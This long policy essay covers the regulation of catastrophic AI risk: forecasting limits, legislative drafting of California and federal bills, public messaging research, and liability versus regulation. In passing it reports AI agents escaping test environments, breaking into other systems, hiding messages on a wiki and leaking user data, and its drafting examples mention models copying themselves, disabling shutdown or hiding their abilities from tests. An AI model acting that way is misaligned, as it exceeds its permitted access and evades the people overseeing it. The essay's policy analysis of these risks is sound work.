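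In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor propose "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks", together with efforts to reduce uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal, because its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they oppose safety laws they regard as overly aggressive, such as SB 1047, but their reasoning does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they should have been clearer that resilience is also valuable against such diffuse harms.

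Resilience measures such as better vaccines and more secure software protect people from every model, including stolen and foreign ones, whereas a restriction such as a filter protects them only from the model that has it. These measures are also worth having whether or not superintelligence is near. But resilience works only if a disaster leaves society able to recover. A vaccine that arrives in three months would not help if nobody could stop an AI system after three days.

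But if AI turns out not to be a normal technology, a government that avoided drastic measures will have made things much worse. Weighing that mistake against the mistake of taking drastic measures needlessly seems to require knowing how likely each one is, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anybody knows.

### Why extinction odds may be a poor guide to policy

They gave their reasons a year earlier in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a theory. This is possible for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises. There is no comparable model of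 technological progress and politics.

Estimates of extinction risk rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

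Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust about very rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. When the truth is one in a million, the second forecaster's figure is 10,000 times too high. Yet if the two predict different sets of events, it takes between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring rule, before the first is 95 per cent likely to have the better score. Common scoring rules penalise underestimates much more heavily. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance incurs an infinite penalty if it happens, so anyone unsure of the odds has reason to guess high.

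Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to restrict people, though not to the forecasts as research. They argue that a democracy should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing a model openly for anyone to download and adapt, which would place a definite burden on some people to prevent a speculative harm to all.

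This seriously weakens any calculation that justifies a cap on AI research by assuming it would lower the yearly chance of extinction by one in five million, because nobody can tell whether it would. But it does not follow that governments should leave AI research alone. An official who doesn't know the odds should not assume they are negligible, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that probabilities are useful because they show over time who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to use them for questions that will be answered in the next year or two, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test, but a weaker reason to use them for extinction.

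Since the incidents of 2026, officials have been able to count AI escapes from test environments. But they still have no model that relates the frequency of small escapes to that of one that would cause human extinction, like the model astronomers use to relate small asteroid impacts to catastrophic ones.

### "The missing quadrant"

Narayanan and Kapoor have since written with Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2025 report on which Wiener based SB 53. Their essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously how slowly people and organisations change. Many AI executives believe in the power and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. According to the essay, some of the industry's fiercest critics believe this too, which is why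 they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles but want to preserve them, and resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Few people take both the power and the obstacles seriously and ask which obstacles should be removed. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

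They call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risk, and treat alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right aims, as one defence among several. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to depend on keeping those models out of the wrong hands. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to start measuring it. They see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results.

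Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters who support SB 27, think AI could soon do such research better than people. Repeated tests could show within months which side is closer to the truth, so this disagreement is easier to resolve than the one about extinction. But early warning is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it. A state that began drafting a law only after agents passed the test might need another year to enact it.

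### Existing harms as a source of existential risk

Some researchers think the conflict between present and future harms is partly an illusion. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow from Toby Ord the idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could push governments to build or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems already in use can act in the same way, and they trace several routes:

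- Social media algorithms spread misinformation and deepen political division. A distrustful public then refuses vaccines in a pandemic much worse than Covid-19.
- Cheap facial recognition and other surveillance help a repressive government to make itself permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.
- Rivalry over AI between countries raises the risk of nuclear war, and it tempts developers to neglect safety as their systems become more powerful.

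None of these routes requires superintelligence. However, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much any of them adds to the risk. Some routes are also more plausible than others. Surveillance clearly could entrench a dictatorship, but a program that marks down nurses who took time off to raise children could probably endanger humanity only by adding a little to a general loss of trust.

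If the hypothesis is right, people who fear extinction have a reason to support some laws on existing harms, but they would still have to compare those laws with more direct measures. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, and AI-driven misinformation raises this to 1.1 per cent. A law that halved the misinformation's effect would lower the chance by 0.05 percentage points. A vaccine programme that cut the original 1 per cent risk by a tenth would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, twice as much.

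Someone who judged existing harms only by their contribution to extinction would also have different priorities from most campaigners. They would put surveillance and disinformation first and might never get to hiring software. The rejected nurse could fairly answer that she deserves protection whether or not her case affects humanity's survival. The hypothesis gives another reason for laws on existing harms, but it doesn't change what triggers those laws or what duties they impose. A ban on police facial recognition might make a permanent dictatorship slightly less likely, but it would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks out of a test.

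## Why drafters leave extinction out of the text

The word "extinction" does not appear in SB 53, or in the title, findings or definitions of SB 1047. Drafters have since moved closer to the subject by naming loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which are steps toward the extinction that many of their supporters fear. They have both legal and political reasons for leaving extinction itself out, but the legal reasons explain less than one might expect.

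### The words in the bills

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), warned in its findings that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might help people create weapons of mass destruction. That warning concerns human misuse. AI that acts by itself appears only later, in the definition of a safety incident, which includes a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of a model's weights. The bill would also have required developers to explain how their tests addressed the possibility that someone could use a model to create another powerful model in a way that might cause critical harm, a cautious precursor to today's clauses on recursive self-improvement.

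California's SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, mentions no danger in its title, but its findings include "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks. The phrase appears again in the list of incidents that a developer must report. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has almost the same definitions.

The bills of December 2026 go further. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53 that counts recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 27 has human control in its title and limits AI research itself. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), legislators described the Senate bills as a package that would include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

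| Bill | Subject of the title | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safe and secure innovation | Not named, but autonomous behaviour and escaped weights are safety incidents | Not named, but tests must consider whether a model could help create another |
| SB 53 (2025) | Transparency | Named in the findings and the list of incidents | Not named |
| RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Responsible AI safety and education | Named in the list of incidents | Not named |
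| AB 1 (December 2026) | Safety standards, review and enforcement | Wider reporting of such incidents | Counts as a catastrophic risk |
| SB 27 (December 2026) | Keeping human control of AI | In the title | A cap on research computing and a delay before new models do research |

In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is always a risk of deaths, injuries or losses above a certain number. AB 1 also counts recursive self-improvement, a process that could run for months without hurting anyone. Bauer-Kahan's web page presenting the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), bases its argument on the "loss-of-control incidents" of the previous summer and mentions neither recursive self-improvement nor extinction.

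Extinction does appear in documents written about the bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis prepared for legislators before a June 2024 hearing, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who feared "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The same committee's analysis of the next bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written fifteen months later, opens more mildly, with "potential catastrophic harms that many experts have warned of". California judges can consult such analyses when a law's wording is ambiguous, so extinction could come up in court even though the statute doesn't mention it.

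### What a court or an agency would need

When a company's product hurts somebody, a court decides whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether its conduct caused it. No court would exist after human extinction, so a judge applying an extinction clause would have to rule on risk alone and decide how much of that risk came from one particular model.

Foreseeability would be easier to prove than causation. Many experts have predicted extinction by AI, so a developer could hardly claim that it had never considered the possibility. But their estimates usually cover all AI over many decades, so they give a judge little help in assessing a particular model. To see why causation is harder, suppose one company's model helps a second company design a better one, a thief copies the better one, and years later a model developed from the stolen copy escapes human control. Each company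 could fairly argue that its own contribution would have been harmless without the others. If a chatbot helped someone make a virus, investigators could at least read the conversations to see what help it gave.

Government agencies also need something they can measure. In 1980 the US Supreme Court threw out a federal workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the agency responsible had not first shown that existing levels posed a significant risk. According to the lead opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The justices were interpreting one federal statute, so the decision does not bind California's Office of Emergency Services. Still, it indicates the sort of evidence judges hope to see, which nobody can supply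 for extinction.

A vague law also invites a constitutional challenge, because people must be able to tell what the law forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime and then guess how dangerous it would be. The Court did not generally object to laws that require judging the risk of a person's actual conduct. An extinction clause seems closer to the clause in *Johnson*, since a judge would have to imagine an unprecedented chain of future events. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws, so the clause might survive, but a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to challenge it in court, which could take years.

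SB 1047 also had a vague clause, which covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A judge could at least have compared a new harm with the three that the bill described in detail, whereas no other harm is comparable to extinction.

Governments can still regulate the risk of very large and very unlikely disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors under a standard of "adequate protection" for the public, which is no more precise than "unreasonable risk". The standard works because an expert agency has written detailed rules to implement it, and because engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often pumps and valves fail. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who has to show that the reactor is safe, rather than on the government.

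Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants something like this for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would create a federal agency to license the training and deployment of models. The agency could in principle ask every applicant about extinction, but it would have to tell them what evidence would satisfy it, and AI has no equivalent of a failure rate for valves. Officials would then have a great deal of discretion, and different officials could cite the same lack of proof to approve every model or to refuse every one.

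### Trying to write the clause

The difficulties are easier to see in an actual sentence. Imagine a drafter who begins with this one:

> A developer shall not release a model that poses an existential risk.

Almost every word causes trouble. An existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a judge would have to decide what those prospects are and whether, say, a world in which nobody needs to work has lost them. The verb "poses" has no size. If a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough, the clause forbids every model, and if the danger has to be probable, it may forbid none. And "release" leaves out the models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, where many people expect the trouble to start. The drafter tries again:

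> A developer shall not train, use or release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of human extinction.

A law could forbid "unreasonable" risks of extinction. Everyone knows what extinction is, and judges often decide what is unreasonable by weighing the likely harm against the cost of avoiding it. At $10 million per life, the loss of 8 billion lives comes to $80 quadrillion. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing that, the expected loss is $80 million, and a developer might reasonably refuse to spend $1 billion on safeguards. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $80 billion, and refusing looks reckless. The verdict depends on which probability is right, and no expert witness could determine that.

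A numerical threshold, such as a ban on any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, would make the clause precise but no easier to apply. The developer will find a forecaster who puts the chance at one in 5 million, the attorney general will find one who puts it at one in 10,000, and both forecasters may be sincere.

What the clause needs is something that people can observe, so the drafter asks what a model would probably have to do before it could endanger humanity, and writes that down:

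> A developer shall not use or release a model that, in tests approved by the state, copies itself to outside computers, disables its own shutdown, or develops a more capable model without human help, unless the state has approved its safeguards.

Under a law based on defined tests, the attorney general has to prove a test result and a missing approval. The company can run the same tests beforehand to find out whether it needs approval. An engineer who doesn't believe AI could cause extinction can still run them honestly.

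The repaired clause covers only the routes that its drafter thought of, and a model that hides its abilities could pass the tests. The clause would also miss a gradual loss of control in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI systems, without any system escaping. A careful drafter would therefore require companies to report the same behaviour when it happens outside tests, and would let officials add to the list. The resulting clause no longer mentions extinction, and its subject matter is similar to that of AB 1 and SB 27.

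Legislators can still write in a bill's findings that loss of control over advanced AI might lead to human extinction, because the state would never have to prove that against a particular company. But a company whose model had caused $2 billion in damage might then argue that the law was meant only for threats to the whole species. Mentioning smaller disasters in the findings as well would mostly remove that risk.

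Legal caution is therefore a good explanation for why drafters leave extinction out of triggers and duties. They also leave it out of the findings, which legal caution explains poorly and politics explains better.

### What extinction does to a coalition

Legislators can bargain over a numerical threshold. In July 2025, SB 53 set its threshold at more than 100 casualties, according to a California Assembly analysis, and by September the threshold was 50. New York's bill changed in the same way. Extinction offers no intermediate figure to settle on, and a legislator who thinks the whole idea absurd has little to negotiate about.

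Naming specific dangers also lets a sponsor talk to people who have never thought about superintelligence. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed* introduced the bill by citing hazards "from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons". Senator Josh Becker's appeal to consumer protection may help SB 27 reach the same people. His allies can be much blunter. According to Newsweek, Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode AI Action, which co-sponsors the bills, wrote that "humanity will not surrender control of its future" and compared recursive self-improvement to Russian roulette.

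Mentioning extinction does not necessarily sink a bill. Members of the Assembly could read about human extinction in the opening paragraphs of the committee's analysis of SB 1047, and two months later the Assembly passed the bill comfortably. But the analysis was only a briefing paper, and it is impossible to know whether the bill would have passed with the same words in its findings.

### What moves the public

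Experiments and surveys provide the best evidence that extinction is a weak political message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people have trouble with the subject of extinction for several reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they tend to dismiss the message and hold on to their existing beliefs. Most people also underestimate how fast anything grows when it keeps doubling, which makes forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement seem unreal. And people engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child who confided in a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an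 AI takeover. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after well-publicised warnings from experts, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press ran stories about AI and suicide in August 2025.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any successful warning can be said to resemble something in the audience's experience.

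They also draw on a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the four researchers work. The survey, conducted in June 2025, questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. In polls that include this one, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when Seismic asked people which problems mattered most, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator who ignores loss of control will therefore probably lose few votes over it.

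A larger experiment had a similar result. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a trial in which 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and answered questions about their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well as opinions. Jobs did very well in one test and only moderately in the other. This is not surprising, since the tests used different measures and different people, but it suggests that campaigners should trust the bottom of these rankings more than the order above it.

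Warnings about extinction may be unpersuasive without being harmful. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test the complaint that such warnings distract people from existing harms. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot rule out a different effect from years of such coverage. They also cannot rule out that attention to extinction leaves legislators less time for existing harms, even if the public stays concerned about them.

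All of this evidence is indirect for a drafter, because the participants were choosing what would make them sign a petition or join a campaign, and hardly any voters read a bill's findings. A sponsor could campaign on children and jobs while the text named extinction, or the reverse. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that extinction is a real danger, and they hope that public anger about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce it. The message test and the Seismic survey also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. People have now read about loss of control in the news, so it might score higher today.

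### Legislators who have heard the argument

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that lobbyists and political insiders largely decide what happens on issues the public does not care much about. If they are right about how little the public cares about AI, the views of a few dozen legislators on extinction may matter more than those of a thousand survey participants.

ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, has concentrated on those legislators. A team of three briefed British parliamentarians directly about the risk of extinction, and more than 100 of them, from several parties, have publicly supported its call for AI safety measures. This fits Nate Soares's case for candour and is hard to reconcile with the idea that no elected politician will discuss the risk of extinction.

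But ControlAI is reporting on its own work, and a count of supporters leaves out the people who listened and declined. Some of the 100 might also have signed after a briefing about cyberattacks. Signing is much easier for a politician than voting against a powerful industry, and Britain's own AI bill has stalled. A fairer test would be to brief a randomly chosen half of a legislature about extinction and the other half about defined harms, then compare how they voted.

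Members of Congress have been more willing than Californian drafters to mention extinction or similar threats. Khanna told CNBC that "there's actually a civilizational extinction risk", and said that he had based his bill on talks with safety organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted. MeriTalk reports that Senator Sanders's bill defines the systems it would ban partly by their capacity to overthrow human governments. That definition has the same weakness as the imaginary drafter's early attempts, because no laboratory can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government.

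Khanna's summary mostly avoids the problem. His ban would apply to models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, and inspectors could look for all of those. Even a legislator who talks openly about extinction seems to end up regulating something else. The exception is a clause that would make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations, which prosecutors could use only if the destruction stopped short of extinction.

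## Whether the state should act before harm occurs

Under most law, a court decides who should pay for harm after someone has suffered it. A prosecutor, likewise, can charge someone with destroying a population only after it has been destroyed. Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, so liability after harm can make people careful without any official telling them what to do. Enforcement before harm lets the state penalise a developer for unsafe practices, order it to change them, or stop its work. Since 2024, legislators and AI companies have argued about which approach to rely on, often over a few words in a penalty clause.

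### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Economists usually start from four factors that Steven Shavell set out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), two of which tend to favour liability. First, a company normally knows more than an official about its own activities, including the cost and effectiveness of each precaution, and the threat of a lawsuit leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Second, liability is cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must visit careful companies as well as careless ones. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* adds that this saving allows courts to examine a company's behaviour in more detail than a regulator would.

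The other two factors favour regulation. A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has no financial reason to worry about the part it could not pay for. It may also escape a lawsuit because the victims don't know who hurt them, can't prove it, or discover the injury many years later.

For frontier AI, some of the four factors favor liability and others favor regulation. Developers know far more about their own models than any state agency does, although governments know more about some of the dangers, such as how to build a nuclear weapon. Developers also have a good chance of escaping lawsuits for some harms. If a thief copies a model and uses it to empty bank accounts, the account holders will struggle to find out which model was used, let alone whose carelessness let the thief copy it. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984)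 concludes that either method can be better than the other, and that using both is generally better than using one alone. The right mix for AI depends heavily on how large the possible harm is relative to the developer's assets.

### What a company will pay for safety

Suppose that a company is considering a safeguard that would make a disaster less likely. If the disaster happened, the company would owe damages for all the harm, but it cannot lose more than its assets. A company that cares only about money will therefore buy the safeguard when

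cost of safeguard < fall in probability × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

A safeguard is worth buying for society if it costs less than the full harm multiplied by the reduction in the probability of that harm. A company that is liable for the harm can lose no more than its assets, so its calculation can differ from society's once the harm exceeds them. For example, a company with $50 billion in assets might consider a $200 million safeguard that cuts the probability of disaster by one in 1,000. The safeguard would reduce the company's expected losses by at most $50 million, so the company would lose money by buying it, but society would benefit if the disaster would cause more than $200 billion in harm.

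| Harm if the disaster happens | Value of the safeguard to society | Liability it saves the company | Does the company buy it? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | No | No |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million | No | Yes |
| Human extinction, at $10 million per life | $80 trillion | Nothing | No | Yes |

A company rightly declines to spend $200 million on a safeguard that would avoid an expected loss of $1 million. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, society would gain $1 billion from the safeguard, but the company still declines because bankruptcy would limit what it pays to $50 billion. Nobody could sue after extinction, so liability gives the company no incentive to prevent it, although its directors have other reasons to do so, since they would die too.

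A company with $3 trillion in assets would buy the safeguard in the second case. Liability therefore works better on the largest technology companies than on independent laboratories, unless a large company moves its AI work into a subsidiary with little money of its own.

As the first row shows, a company with $50 billion could pay in full for a harm of $1 billion, the threshold in California's SB 53. A legislator concerned only with accidents of that size could therefore rely mainly on the courts, provided that developers were unlikely to escape suit. This is awkward for drafters because much of the case for acting early comes from harms hundreds of times larger than the threshold.

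### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages after extinction, or collect more than a developer and its insurers can pay. But a badly controlled model may well cause some smaller harm first, and Weil proposes that courts then make its developer pay for the larger risk it took. In one of his examples, a company's AI system runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages, because a system that deceives people to reach its goal might have done something far worse.

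In the example above, leaving out the safeguard adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also creates a 20 per cent chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If courts award $5 billion in punitive damages for every such near miss, the company can expect to pay a fifth of that, or $1 billion. That is more than the $200 million safeguard costs, and the company could afford the award if the near miss happened.

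Making the company pay for near misses works only if they are fairly common. The safeguard already saves the company $50 million in expected liability for the disaster itself, so it must save at least another $150 million in expected liability for near misses. Because a court cannot collect more than $50 billion from this company, a near miss must have a probability of at least 0.3 per cent, three times that of the disaster. If a model behaved perfectly until it was too powerful to stop, there would be no near miss for which a court could award damages.

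The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several near misses in 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also used a German wiki as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and got into a non-public Australian government health portal. Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing a claim from any of these victims could have considered what similar agents might do next time. But the public knows much of this because OpenAI disclosed it, and a company facing a $5 billion award for each incident would have a strong reason to disclose less, so the proposal would probably also need a law requiring companies to report incidents.

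American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If the ordinary damages were $10 million, an award of nine times that amount would be $90 million, far below $5 billion. The Court has sometimes compared an award with the harm that the conduct could have caused, as in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), and a lawyer could cite that precedent. It is unclear whether judges would accept a hypothetical trillion-dollar disaster as the basis for comparison. State laws also commonly reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would need legislatures to relax that condition.

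He would also make developers buy insurance for more harm than they could pay for themselves. An insurer with its own money at stake would do part of a regulator's job by inspecting the laboratory, charging careless companies more, and refusing to cover reckless projects, which would stop them before they hurt anyone. American nuclear plants already carry compulsory insurance, backed by a shared fund, but the total is only about $16 billion. A $1 trillion policy would tie up roughly all the capital of the world's reinsurers. California also forbids companies to insure against punitive damages, so insurers there would not pay the awards on which the scheme relies. And after extinction, nobody would be left to file a claim against either the insurer or the developer.

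### SB 1047 before and after August 2024

Until it was amended in August 2024, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that broke the bill's safety duties, even if no harm had occurred. A company could have faced a penalty for leaving out required safeguards, for example.

Anthropic wanted this changed, and in July 2024 it sent California's legislators a letter offering to support the bill if they amended it. The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so officials were likely to prescribe the wrong ones and developers would waste effort following them. This argument applies Shavell's point about knowledge to a young industry. Anthropic preferred to let each company write its own safety plan and have courts consider the plan's quality if a catastrophe occurred.

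Senator Wiener accepted much of the request. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains the changes. Under the amended bill, a developer would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". The attorney general could still seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but the bill no longer listed full shutdown or deletion of the model among the remedies. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which he called a high but reachable bar.

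Wiener also dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing one. Developers now only had to take reasonable care, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" of safety.

After these changes, the company that left off its safeguards would have owed no penalty as long as its model caused no harm, unless the attorney general could persuade a court that the omission itself created an imminent risk. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but breaking that ban would not by itself have led to a fine either.

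Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said Anthropic's proposal was like barring drug regulators from requiring clinical trials. Mowshowitz was milder. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he thought the compromises weakened the bill's protections "somewhat" to meet objections, but still called it the best light-touch bill anyone would ever get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom vetoed it a few weeks later.

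Anthropic had a reasonable case against detailed rules but a weaker one against penalties. SB 1047 already left each company to write its own safety framework, and an official can see that a company has broken its own promise without knowing which practices work. SB 53 now penalises such breaches without requiring proof of harm. Under SB 53, California can therefore act before harm occurs to enforce promises and disclosures, but it cannot stop a model.

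### The federal takedown of June 2026

The federal government has already stopped AI models before any disaster, without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to distribute its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 anywhere in the world or share them with non-US citizens. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes the company's announcement that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers. The essay objects that a few officials took down a product with millions of users because of concerns they did not explain publicly.

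Anthropic could hardly have predicted the order. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that the administration's written policy and its officials' statements all suggested that the company was free to release the model, and that a planned voluntary testing programme had not yet begun. However, the company was in a bitter dispute with the Department of War at the time. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the shortage of known facts troubling in itself and urged Congress to pass a law. People who distrust regulation and people who want more of it thus both complained that the government was using a drastic power with no published test for when it applied.

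### Two bills in Congress and a leaked draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have backed two federal proposals. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that had still not been formally introduced in December 2026, according to Newsweek. They introduced the other, the FRONTIER Act, as a bill in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, traces FRONTIER to a discussion draft from June. That draft was probably the Great American AI Act, which would make FRONTIER its successor rather than a rival. FRONTIER would require licensed independent evaluators, following set standards, to assess developers for catastrophic risk. It would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

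Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk.

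Hashim says the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected that the court had no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The objection is a little unfair, since the department's whole case would be about that harm, but an instruction to weigh one side can change the outcome of a close case.

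Hashim's more serious point is that Anthropic's draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which FRONTIER would not, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. He credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. He also thinks it was clearly written by a company that wanted to protect itself after an erratic government had targeted it.

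Anthropic promised within days to change its draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the language on overriding state law, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the casualty and damage thresholds, which came from California's laws. He made no specific commitment on blocking models. He wanted courts to act fast in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. But he thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse.

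Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplaces, where officials weigh ordinary dangers against benefits and can correct a mistake. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, because a loss of control might be permanent. He also thinks this is better than the current situation, in which the government can do the same thing and there is no formal way to challenge it.

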